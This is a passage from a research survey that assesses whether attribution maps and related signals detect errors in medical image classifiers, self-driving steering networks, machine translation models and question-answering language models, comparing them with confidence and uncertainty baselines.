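Earlier work, as Chapagai and colleagues describe it, supports the same conclusion. Zain and colleagues concluded from the Hanoi X-rays alone that overlap between a heatmap and an annotated box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. Ademola and Bodhani combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which cases to pass to a person and reported marginal gains, but only within one dataset. Mamun and colleagues found that the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable at new sites while the models' probabilities became less reliable.

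### Maps that look the same for right and wrong answers

An older comparison suggests when a difference between maps should be visible. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built synthetic images whose class depended on whether they contained one cross or two. A box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the class in the training images, but it indicated the wrong class in the test images. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts and pneumonia on real X-rays, and in some cases the hospital or the camera angle was a similarly misleading cue.

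In an appendix, they averaged the integrated gradients maps of right and wrong predictions separately. The two averages clearly differed for the synthetic images. For the real X-rays they saw no obvious pattern.

The synthetic task is close to ideal for a heatmap because the true evidence and the misleading cue are separate objects. But the hospital where an X-ray was taken can affect the whole image, including the parts that a doctor would examine. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the causes of poor generalisation may not always have a specific location. However, they compared the averaged maps only by eye, and averaging would blur any difference that appears in a different place in each patient. Their comparison therefore doesn't rule out a detector that could separate the individual maps.

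Their main experiments compared whole networks. One training method penalised a network if scrambling the irrelevant part of an image changed its internal representation. On pneumonia X-rays with the misleading camera angle, the method raised the AUROC for recognising the disease from 0.20 to 0.68, even though the overlap between the integrated gradients map and the marked region fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

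Retinal scans give a similar impression. In *ReLaX*, Wen, Sorenson and Ehrlich (2021) reviewed two earlier classifiers of retinal disease whose heatmaps experts had approved, and criticized the explanations for varying little between right and wrong classifications. One classifier's developers had noted that its heatmaps still fell on the correct area when its predictions were wrong. This is weak evidence because that classifier was 99.6% accurate on 968 test scans, so it made only about four errors.

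Wen and colleagues responded with a finer measure, the share of the Grad-CAM attribution that fell on each of seven retinal layers in a scan. They compared a new scan's shares with the averages for correct predictions of the same disease. These averages show what a normal map looks like, which a user would have needed to know in the hammerhead example.

Wen and colleagues' own classifier made two mistakes on the 968 scans. In one, it called a scan with swelling normal, and the innermost layer received 16.8% of the attribution, 5.8 standard deviations above the 8.0% average for correct normal scans. In the other, the layer furthest from its average was only 1.74 standard deviations away. Fewer than 20 of 242 correctly classified scans (up to 8%) had a larger excess in that layer. A threshold low enough to catch both mistakes would raise about 77 false alarms if it also flagged 8% of the other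 966 scans. Wen and colleagues conclude that errors do not go undetected, but two errors are too few to support that claim, and they did not compare their method with the classifier's confidence.

### Learning which maps go with errors

One can train a detector on examples instead of using a rule about the chest or the retina to define a bad map in advance. Tersol Montserrat, Loftus and Daihes (2023) did this in *A Saliency-based Clustering Framework for Identifying Aberrant Predictions* for a commercial system that detects limb fractures in animal X-rays. They call a prediction aberrant if it rests on features unrelated to a fracture, even if the animal has one.

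Their method cuts out the region that the heatmap highlights and passes the cut-out and the heatmap to a second network. This network, trained on a small labelled set, places similar cases near each other, and a further step then sorts the cases into six clusters. Experts reviewed cases where the heatmap had missed the marked fracture. They judged 81% of those in one cluster and 25% of those in another to be aberrant, but few or none in the other four. The cluster with the 81% rate consisted mostly of zoomed-out views of the animal.

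The original system had a precision of 76.8%. In the five clusters other than the worst, precision ranged from 91.5% to 100%, but recall fell by 7.2%. This is a large improvement for a product in use. The heatmap's contribution is less clear, because the second network also sees part of the X-ray and could just be recognising whether it looks like a fracture. Tersol Montserrat and colleagues didn't test whether rejecting the least confident predictions would have raised precision as much.

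### Steering

The most favourable results for heatmaps come from studies of driving systems that take a camera image and output a steering angle. Because the output is a single number, it has no class probability to use as a confidence baseline, so researchers have to measure uncertainty another way.

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a network to predict the error of PilotNet, a steering network, from PilotNet's heatmap for each frame. The error was the difference between PilotNet's steering angle and the correct one. For comparison, they trained the same predictor on the camera images. The table gives the share of unsafe frames (those with a steering error over five degrees) that each version detected.

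| Steering wheel angle | Predictor trained on heatmaps | Predictor trained on camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The heatmap helped most on gentle bends and made no difference on sharp ones. Mohseni and colleagues didn't report how many safe frames each version flagged. A predictor that raises more alarms will usually catch more errors, so the 42% and 18% are hard to compare. They describe the results as preliminary and didn't test a measure of uncertainty for comparison.

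*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) needs no examples of failure. It learns what heatmaps look like during normal driving and raises an alarm when they become unusual. To make each heatmap, it averages the gradient of the steering angle with respect to each pixel over several noisy copies of a frame. It then reduces the map to a single score in one of three ways: the map's average brightness, the change since the previous frame, or how badly an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds its input) trained on normal maps reconstructs it. The alarm threshold depends on the false alarm rate the user will accept in normal driving.

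In a simulator, ThirdEye anticipated up to 98% of more than 350 failures, up to three seconds ahead. The failures came from bad weather, darkness, or faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced into the networks. ThirdEye detected about 30% more failures than SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder to the camera images and does not use the steering network's internal workings.

Two years later, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both tools with direct estimates of uncertainty on 265 failures from the same simulator. One estimate came from an ensemble, a group of separately trained steering networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network repeatedly while randomly switching off some of its neurons. The comparison used the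 F₃ score, which combines precision P and recall R but gives much more weight to recall:

$$F_3=\frac{10\,PR}{9P+R}$$

A detector with 25% precision and 90% recall gets an F₃ of 71%, so a detector can score well despite many false alarms. The table gives percentages averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F₃, all failures | F₃, extreme weather | F₃, moderate weather | F₃, faulty networks |
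|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 66 | 47 | 84 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 76 | 71 | 67 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78 | 94 | 90 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 |

ThirdEye still caught more failures than SelfOracle, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. An ensemble of five networks caught more failures with far fewer false alarms. Computing the heatmaps also made ThirdEye about 105 times slower than the ensembles. Grewal and colleagues tried many settings for the uncertainty methods and picked the best, which favours those methods, but ensembles of 5, 10 and 50 networks all reached at least 90%. They didn't test whether adding heatmaps to an ensemble would improve it.

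### What the driving detectors may have learned

A learned detector can succeed where a fixed rule fails because it can use any feature of the map that correlates with errors, positively or negatively. This works best on a narrow task, where the feature keeps the same meaning from one image to the next. In the simulator, a normal map shows two bright lines along the edges of the lane, so an unusual map stands out. Driving failures are also easier to predict than a wrong diagnosis, which is a single decision on an X-ray that may look ordinary. A car usually leaves the road after a series of bad steering decisions, often in fog or snow that the network never saw in training, and the detector needs only one suspicious score in the seconds before.

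The features that make this possible may be unrelated to agreement between the map and the output. PilotNet made larger errors on sharper bends, partly because it had no navigation data to indicate which way to turn at a junction. A heatmap that traces the edges of the road shows how sharp the bend is, so the failure predictor could have learned to predict errors at junctions without checking what PilotNet relied on. A simple baseline would raise an alarm whenever PilotNet outputs a large steering angle.

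ThirdEye has no reference location at all and measures only how unusual the map is. The version that Grewal and colleagues tested, as the best of the three, uses the change between frames. With $h_{t,p}$ for the score of pixel p at time t and N for the number of values in the map, Stocco and colleagues define this change as

$$\nabla h_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p\left(h_{t,p}-h_{t-1,p}\right)=\bar h_t-\bar h_{t-1}$$

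The second equality follows because the average of the differences is the difference of the averages. The formula as printed therefore measures only the change in the map's overall brightness. If the highlights moved from the lane to a hedge without becoming brighter or dimmer, the score would be zero. A sudden change in brightness may well precede a failure, but it isn't evidence that the network was relying on the wrong part of the image.

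The results for faulty networks are the best evidence that the maps contain information the camera images lack. These networks failed in ordinary sunny weather, where ThirdEye's F₃ was 84% and SelfOracle's was 57%. The ensembles' F₃ of 93% complicates this interpretation. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles and seem to have run them on existing recordings. If so, the ensembles had no access to the faulty network that was driving, and the images must have contained enough signs of trouble to predict failures, such as a car drifting towards the edge of the road, even though SelfOracle missed many of them.

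Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained detectors to predict the failures of two driving systems from their internal activations. The detectors reached AUROCs of 0.780 for a system that maps lanes and 0.868 for one that plans the car's path. Detectors without access to the activations did better, reaching 0.825 from the lane mapper's outputs alone and 0.924 from the planner's path together with the car's own motion and the driving command. Activations are not attribution maps, but neither Mohseni and colleagues nor Stocco and colleagues ruled out that detectors without heatmaps could have predicted errors just as well.

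Driving research still uses heatmaps, mostly to compare systems rather than to catch individual errors. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a system with better-focused maps committed fewer traffic infractions. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) describes a network that steered poorly even though its attribution shifted as expected for driving on the left.

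Newer failure monitors tend to use signals other than heatmaps. *EvoEye* (2026) predicts collisions from data that the parts of a driving system exchange while running. At a false alarm rate of 5% per frame, its detection rate for dangerous frames was 15 and 24 percentage points higher than that of the best competing monitor in two simulated scenarios, and each prediction took about 6 milliseconds. *TRIM* (2026) monitors 3D object detection using statistics of the network's activations. Confidence is not enough for this task, according to the paper, because an overlooked object may leave no detection to which a confidence score could apply. Heatmaps that explain detections have the same limitation, since there may be no detection to explain.

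## Does weak reliance on the source sentence reveal invented translations?

A translation should take its content from the source sentence. The whole source is the relevant evidence, so nobody has to outline a relevant region first, as they would for a lung or a lane in an image. A detector needs only source reliance, which is the share of the attribution that goes to the source. Translators can also judge whether the source supports a translation without knowing whether what the translation says is true.

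Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) studied naturally occurring hallucinations in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They trained a German-English model and collected its translations of about 1.3 million ordinary sentences. Professional translators labelled 3,415 of these. A fully detached hallucination has no support in the source. For example, a sentence about opening the windows to enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A strongly detached hallucination keeps a fragment of the source, as when a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became a description of a hotel there. Oscillatory hallucinations repeat words or phrases. A mistranslated name or a missing clause counts as an error but not as a hallucination.

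The labels describe the text, not how the model produced it, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that they can't say whether the model had disregarded the source. They have some reason to suspect it had, because the fully detached hallucinations contained long strings of words that were common in the training data. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) also linked detached and repetitive translations to particular kinds of noise in training data.

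### How the contributions add up

Most of these studies use encoder-decoder transformers. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and the decoder generates the translation one token at a time from those vectors and the tokens it has already generated. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduces ALTI+, a method for measuring how much the source sentence and the earlier translation tokens each contribute to the next token.

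In each layer, a token's new vector $\tilde{x}_i$ is, apart from a constant, the sum of one vector $T_i(x_j)$ for each token j that feeds into it. ALTI+ gives token j more credit the closer its vector comes to the total:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert\tilde{x}_i\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde{x}_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert\tilde{x}_i\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde{x}_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

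The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values. If (3, 1) and (1, 1) add up to (4, 2), their distances from the total are 2 and 4. Subtracting these from 6 leaves 4 and 2, so the two tokens get two thirds and one third of the credit. ALTI+ then multiplies the credits along every path through the layers and adds up the paths. At each step t, the contributions of the source tokens $x_i$ and the earlier target tokens $y_j$ sum to 1:

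$$\sum_i R_t(x_i)+\sum_{j<t}R_t(y_j)=1,\qquad \text{source contribution}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i R_t(x_i)$$

The second formula averages over all T tokens of a translation, so it can hide a small invention. If eight tokens take 0.7 of their attribution from the source and two invented tokens take 0.2, the average is still 0.6. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) gives real examples from English to Spanish. A model translated a bare timestamp as a sentence about a social security bill, with a source contribution of only 0.23. But the translation of "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo" scored 0.58, the same as a correct translation of "Jeez", although nothing in the source corresponds to "amigo".

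### The worst hallucinations stand out

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) tested source contribution on the 3,415 German-English translations, counting 323 of them as hallucinations. The confidence baseline was sequence probability, the average log-probability of the translation's tokens. The paper also tested LaBSE, a separate model that turns sentences in different languages into vectors and measures how similar their meanings are.

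| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE similarity | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |

For fully detached hallucinations, source contribution had more than twice the precision of sequence probability. Over all hallucinations, this advantage disappeared, and its precision of 12.5% was not much better than the 9.5% expected from guessing. Dale and colleagues suggest this is because the score is averaged over the whole translation. Some strongly detached hallucinations scored like fully detached ones, while others scored like ordinary errors.

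LaBSE did about as well as source contribution on fully detached hallucinations and much better overall, without access to the translation model. Source contribution is therefore most useful where no good similarity model exists. *HalOmi* includes languages with little training data, such as Kashmiri and Yoruba. Most of the external checks did much worse on these languages, although one, BLASER-QE, was still the best detector.

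### What the selection of translations changes

These precisions come from a set that is unusually rich in hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues chose the translations with several existing detectors, taking the 250 worst for each and another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4%. About 9% of the set were hallucinations, whereas earlier studies had reported natural rates of 0.2% to 2%. Guerreiro and colleagues expected their model's natural rate to be at the lower end of that range.

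At 90% recall, source contribution flags fewer than 2% of the translations that are not fully detached. If one translation in 1,000 were fully detached and false alarm rates stayed the same, the precision of source contribution would fall from 67% to about 5%, and the precision of sequence probability would fall from 31% to about 1%. False alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, since most translations wouldn't trigger any detector.

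The selection also makes the comparison somewhat unfair. Sequence probability was one of the detectors used to choose the translations, but source contribution was not. This puts sequence probability at a disadvantage, because the set includes correct translations chosen for their low probability but none chosen for their low source contribution. However, the set may also lack hallucinations that only source contribution would have found.

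*HalOmi* used both measures to select translations for annotation, all from one multilingual model and covering 18 translation directions. On average, sequence probability ranked the severity of hallucinations better than source contribution did, scoring 0.79 against 0.74 on a version of AUROC for several levels of severity. Dale and colleagues conclude that the earlier results depended on a single language pair, though the difference in selection may also have contributed.

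They also made the model hallucinate by cutting the output of its cross-attention, the part of the decoder that reads the source, to 30% of its normal strength. The ranking reversed, with source contribution scoring 0.83 and sequence probability 0.72. This is as expected, because the intervention directly reduces the model's reliance on the source, which is what source contribution measures. Success on such artificial hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that the measure will detect natural ones.

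Results for individual words were more favourable. Source contribution detected invented words better than the model's log-probability did. A logistic regression combining the two was noticeably better than either when tested on unseen sentences, so source contribution adds information beyond the model's confidence. The combination may work better because the two measures make different mistakes. Log-probability tends to be low at the beginning of a sentence, where many continuations are possible, while source contribution tends to be low at the end of a word, which the model can complete from the letters it has already generated.

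To find omissions, it helps to reverse the measure and calculate how much the translation used each source word, rather than how much each output word relies on the source. In *HalOmi*, this detected omissions with a score of 0.77, compared with 0.56 for sequence probability.

Source contribution can also help choose a replacement for a bad translation. Dale and colleagues tested this on 200 sentences, most of which had produced errors or hallucinations. They generated ten alternative translations of each by randomly switching off some of the model's neurons, then kept the one with the highest source contribution. This raised the share of correct translations from 20% to 49%. Choosing by LaBSE similarity instead raised it to 56%.

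### Hallucinations that rely on the source

A model can also rely heavily on the source and still write something unrelated to it. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested three hypotheses about how the source contributes to hallucinations. The *low* hypothesis is that the source contributes less to hallucinations than to good translations. The *local* hypothesis is that hallucinations depend on a few source words, and the *static* hypothesis is that the pattern of contributions stays the same from one output word to the next.

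They altered English sentences by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a word at the front. They then found 2,200 cases where a good Chinese translation had changed almost completely. Using relevance propagation, they calculated contributions that sum to 1 at each step, as in ALTI+. The source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the original translations, by about 0.1.

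This seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who found that the source contribution dropped sharply in hallucinations. However, they caused hallucinations by inserting an unknown token among the words already translated, while Xu and colleagues altered the source. The model may focus on whichever text contains the strange word, whether that is the source or its own translation. The attribution methods also differed, so the cause of the discrepancy isn't certain.

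Low source contribution identified natural, fully detached hallucinations well in German-English translation, so Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the low-contribution hypothesis does not hold for actual hallucinations is too strong. Their tests on natural hallucinations measured how the contributions were distributed over the source, not their total.

The results supported the other two hypotheses better. To test locality, Xu and colleagues averaged each source word's contribution over the translation and calculated the share of source words whose average exceeded a threshold. To test staticity, they measured how similar the contributions were in neighbouring stretches of the translation. The table shows how many standard deviations hallucinations differed from the original translations.

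| Attribution method | Share of source words above threshold, repetitive | Share of source words above threshold, fluent | Staticity, repetitive | Staticity, fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −1.03 | +0.51 | +1.92 | −1.10 |
| Relevance propagation | −1.05 | −1.13 | +3.16 | +2.16 |

According to both relevance propagation and attention, repetitive hallucinations relied on fewer source words and had a more static pattern. Relevance propagation showed the same for fluent hallucinations, but attention showed the opposite, with reliance on more words and a less static pattern. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest difference for each method, which exaggerates the figures for the number of words relied on but not those for how static the pattern was.

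Ferrando and colleagues found that their models put a lot of attention on the marker that ends the source sentence when the next word depended mainly on the words already translated. The marker contributed almost nothing, so its large attention weight didn't mean that the model was using the source. Guerreiro and colleagues found that most translations with this attention pattern were correct.

### A test on natural hallucinations

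Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the artificial hallucinations, using staticity and the contributions of the first and last source words. They tested it on natural hallucinations in translations of talks into Chinese and of European Union legislation from German into English. Its AUROC was 0.965 for Chinese and 0.914 for German, compared with 0.686 and 0.701 when they used attention weights instead of relevance propagation. Staticity was the more important signal. Removing it lowered the AUROC to 0.800 and 0.766, while removing the contributions of individual words hardly changed the AUROC.

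The translation's probability was no better than chance at detecting hallucinations here, with an AUROC of 0.498 for Chinese and 0.377 for German. Xu and colleagues explain that a faithful translation with rare words can have a low probability, while a hallucination made of common words can have a high one. The German model was also trained on data very different from the legal texts in the test. Probability worked much better on Guerreiro and colleagues' dataset, where the sentences came from the same collection as the training data. Attribution may therefore help most on text unlike the training data, where probability is less reliable.

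Hallucinations made up 27% of the Chinese test set and 45% of the German one, far more than in ordinary use. In a more realistic test, Xu and colleagues translated 10,000 news sentences into Chinese and checked the 20 that each detector found most suspicious. Nine of the classifier's 20 were hallucinations, compared with seven for a sentence-similarity model called LASER. When they set each detector to flag 1% of the sentences and kept only those flagged by both, 89% of those were hallucinations. They didn't check the rest of the 10,000, so the number of hallucinations this combination missed is unknown.

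### Can contributions be both spread out and local?

Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, appear to report the opposite of the local hypothesis. They applied integrated gradients to a Romanian-English model and found that attributions were more spread out over the source for hallucinations than for correct translations. The mean entropy of the attributions was 3.91 (standard deviation 0.50) for hallucinations and 3.51 (0.52) for correct translations. If entropy were normally distributed in both groups, it would separate them with an AUROC of about 0.71.

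The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because Tang and colleagues measured the spread at each step, while Xu and colleagues averaged the contributions over all steps before measuring it. In a hypothetical example, the source sentence has four words, and a correct translation uses each in turn.

| | Correct translation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions at each step | 0.7 for one word, 0.1 for each of the others; a different word leads each time | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 every time |
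| Entropy at each step | 1.36 bits | 1.72 bits |
| Average contributions over four steps | 0.25 for each word | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Similarity between neighbouring steps (cosine) | 0.31 | 1 |

The hallucination's source contributions are more spread out at each step, but it relies on fewer source words overall and the pattern never changes. The table shows each word's share of the total source contribution, and that total could be high or low. High entropy, local contributions, static contributions and low source contribution can therefore occur together. But nobody has measured all four on the same hallucinations. Tang and colleagues had no hallucination labels, so they treated translations with human quality scores below 25 out of 100 as hallucinations, and some of these may be other serious errors.

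A newer analysis of the German-English set supports the static hypothesis but makes the entropy result harder to explain. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) examined attention in all six decoder layers. In fully detached hallucinations, the same source position received the most attention at nearly every step. A score based on this pattern reached an AUROC of 0.957 for fully detached hallucinations, but only 0.672 for strongly detached ones and 0.508 for repetitions.

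Onyshchuk and colleagues also found that attention was more concentrated at each step in hallucinations, whereas Tang and colleagues found that attributions were more spread out. The measure may explain part of the difference. Onyshchuk and colleagues calculated how far the attention would have to move along the sentence to become even. By that measure, a sharp peak at one end of the sentence counts as twice as concentrated as an equally sharp peak in the middle, although both have the same entropy. The studies also used different languages, models and attribution methods, so the conflict remains unresolved.

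The choice of layer also mattered. Concentration in the third layer detected fully detached hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.750 in the last layer. For the other two types, the last layer did worse than guessing. The last layer's weakness may partly explain why a detector based on last-layer attention scored only 0.53 in *HalOmi*. Another possible reason is that most heads in that model put about 75% of their attention on the end-of-sentence marker.

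Onyshchuk and colleagues then applied attention-based detection to summaries of news articles, which can draw on the right words in an article and still misstate their meaning. The method's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was about 57% on two datasets, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained to check claims against a document reached 70% and 74% on the same datasets.

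### Language models that translate

Most of this evidence comes from encoder-decoder models built for translation. A general language model reads the source sentence as part of a longer prompt, which often includes examples of other translations. A low source contribution may then mean that the model used one of the examples, which could be legitimate.

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) tested models that were given five example translations before each sentence. For Tower, a language model with extra training in translation, low source contribution detected fully detached hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.973 from German to English and 0.887 from English to Russian. For Llama-2, the general model from which Tower was developed, the AUROC from English to Russian was only 0.523. Tower's hallucinations were usually exact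 copies of one of the example translations, while Llama-2's were not. A program could find such copies by comparing the text, without an attribution map. The hallucination labels came from another language model, not from translators.

Recent work on translation by language models mostly relies on external checks. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a version of BLASER-QE to find hallucinations for training, and *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) tests language models as judges. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) instead trains classifiers on two speech models' attention to the audio they transcribe or translate.

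Hallucinations have also changed. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes the additions that language models make in commercial translation. Some are refusals, such as an apology for not translating a sentence with strong profanity. Others are explanations of the translation, or one or two plausible extra words. In one case, the source had "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" and the Dutch translation specified that the program was North Korea's.

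Vasileva and Sim could not access the translation model's attention when evaluating its output, so they matched source and target words with a separate program. It flags runs of two or three target words with no counterpart in the source. Flagging single words would catch more additions but risk too many false alarms. LaBSE had done very well on older hallucinations but was inadequate for small additions that fit the topic.

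Even with full access to the model, measuring source reliance might not flag these cases. The refusal was a response to the profanity in the source, so a faithful map could show strong reliance on the source. The model may have inferred "North Korea" from the words about nuclear and ballistic missiles. A map that traced the addition to those words would make it look well supported, although the source never names the country.

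## Does attribution to the prompt or to retrieved documents reveal hallucinated answers?

Source reliance is a sensible measure for translation because a translation should follow its source sentence, but a question usually doesn't contain its own answer. The question "Where was Tsar Peter I born?" doesn't mention Moscow, so a language model has to answer from memory, and an attribution map can only show which words of the question the model used. If the prompt also includes documents, the answer should come from them, and source reliance is a sensible measure again. Researchers usually count an answer from memory as a hallucination if it is false, and an answer from documents as a hallucination if the documents don't support it.

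### Which words of the question did the model use?

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, tested whether the spread of attribution over a question reveals hallucinations when a model answers without retrieved documents. They expected attribution to concentrate on a few words of the question when the answer is correct and to spread over many when it is hallucinated. One pair of examples fits this expectation. When Falcon-40B correctly named Malta as the Mediterranean island with the resort town of Sliema, most of the attribution fell on "town" and "island". When it named Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace as the hero made guardian of Scotland in 1297, the attribution spread over the whole question.

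Hallucinated answers didn't consistently have more diffuse attributions. Snyder and colleagues asked six models about capitals, company founders, birthplaces and general trivia, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it didn't contain the reference answer. This rule matched the majority verdict of three people in 98 of 100 cases. On trivia, attribution entropy was slightly higher for hallucinations, as expected. On the other three topics it was lower on average, so a rule that flags diffuse maps would tend to flag correct answers.

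They also trained classifiers to detect hallucinations, each using one kind of information about the first token of the answer. The table gives the AUROC on new questions, averaged over the six models.

| Information given to the classifier | Trivia | Capitals | Founders | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Output probabilities | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
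| Attention weights | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Internal activations | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Integrated gradients performed worst on every topic, with individual results between 0.34 and 0.68. A classifier that received all four kinds of information did no better than classifiers that each received one.

The set-up may have put the maps at a disadvantage. The first token was nearly always a line break, so the map explained the line break rather than the answer "Moscow". Snyder and colleagues say that combining all the tokens of the answer didn't meaningfully improve results in early tests. Using the first token also weakened the confidence baseline, which relied on the probabilities at the line break. But the activations at the same position gave the best results, so the model's internal state already contained signs of the coming error that the map didn't show.

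Attributions may be more informative when one compares them across several answers to the same question. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RePPL*, sampled ten answers to each question and used average attention weights to measure how much each answer relied on each token of the prompt. For token i, they divided the standard deviation of these ten values by their mean to get $r_i$. With their recommended settings, the score for a prompt of T tokens simplifies to

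$$\text{InnerPPL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log(1+r_i)$$

The score is high when the model relies on the prompt differently each time. On TriviaQA, it detected errors with an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.600 for the raw attention scores.

Huang and colleagues also combined this score with a version of the average log-probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, the log-probability alone had an AUROC between 0.761 and 0.841 on four datasets. Adding the attribution score raised the AUROC by 0.005 on TriviaQA, by about 0.02 on two other datasets, and by 0.053 on CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage.

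Part of this gain may come from sampling ten answers rather than from the attributions, since answers that differ in content will usually differ in attention patterns too. EigenScore, which compares the model's internal representations of the sampled answers and uses no attributions, averaged an AUROC of 0.795 across all models and datasets, against 0.813 for the combined score. Neither method is well suited to a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

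### Removing the keyword that decides the answer

A model can make the same mistake repeatedly because of one misleading phrase. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a model that had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The correct musician is associated with Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue. The second rules out Clapton, but the model still chose him. Tong and colleagues suggest that it had learned a stronger link between Warner Bros. and Clapton, which outweighed the clue against him.

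They call such a learned association a latent key. Let $k_r$ be the key that leads to the right answer and $k_w$ the key that leads to the wrong one. If the model knows the relevant facts, so that each key reliably produces its answer, the odds depend on which key the question x activates:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}\propto\frac{P(k_r)}{P(k_w)}\times\frac{P(x\mid k_r)}{P(x\mid k_w)}$$

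P(k) reflects how common the association was in training, and P(x | k) reflects how closely the wording of the question goes with it.

To test the role of frequency, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and trained three models further on facts about them. When one fact appeared more often than its counterpart, the models' answers shifted towards the person it described. The size of this shift varied widely between models, with the measured preference rising from 0.013 to 0.564 for Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.064 for Llama-3.2.

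They then measured how much single keywords affect answers to questions about scientists in the ScientistQA dataset. They replaced a keyword's vector with the average of all the word vectors and recorded the change in the margin, the difference between the two candidates' average log-probabilities per token. The mean change was 0.453 for 454 wrong answers and 0.500 for 612 right ones. The change was also larger for right answers in each of the five types of keyword, such as awards and education. Flagging the answers that depend most on one keyword would therefore find errors no better than chance, and perhaps slightly worse. As with images, a large change after removal can mean either that the answer is fragile or that it rests on good evidence.

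Their detector instead uses what happens after the removal, in two stages:

1. Neutralise each keyword in turn and record how the margin between the chosen answer and the alternative changes.
2. Delete an influential keyword from the question and repeat the test on the remaining ones.

If the model wrongly chose Clapton, deleting "Warner Bros. Records" removes his advantage. The All-Stars clue then switches the answer to Stewart, and neutralising that clue has a large effect. If the model correctly chose Stewart, the All-Stars clue was the influential one. Deleting it leaves only the record label, which fits both men, so neither answer is clearly favoured and neutralising the label changes little. A classifier trained on the measurements from both stages predicts whether the original answer was right.

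The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. "Known facts" means the ScientistQA questions for which a separate test showed that the model had learned the facts needed to answer. GSM8K contains school math problems, and DROP contains questions about a passage.

| Detector | ScientistQA, known facts | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
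| Best of three detectors using internal states | 0.730 | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
| Best of three detectors using uncertainty | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |

Keyword removal performed best everywhere except in mathematics, where an error may come from a chain of steps rather than one phrase. A program that compared the answers with the scientists' full profiles did even better on ScientistQA, at 0.926 and 0.987, but it requires those profiles.

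Some of the signal may just reflect the model's confidence. The margin after a keyword is removed is the original margin minus the keyword's effect. Since these effects are about equally large for right and wrong answers, a switch to the other candidate may largely reflect a small original margin. However, removal does add something on ScientistQA, where Tong and colleagues report that their detector beat a matched version without the removal measurements. The method also works best with a plausible alternative answer. ScientistQA supplies one in the question, while for GSM8K and DROP another language model had to propose it.

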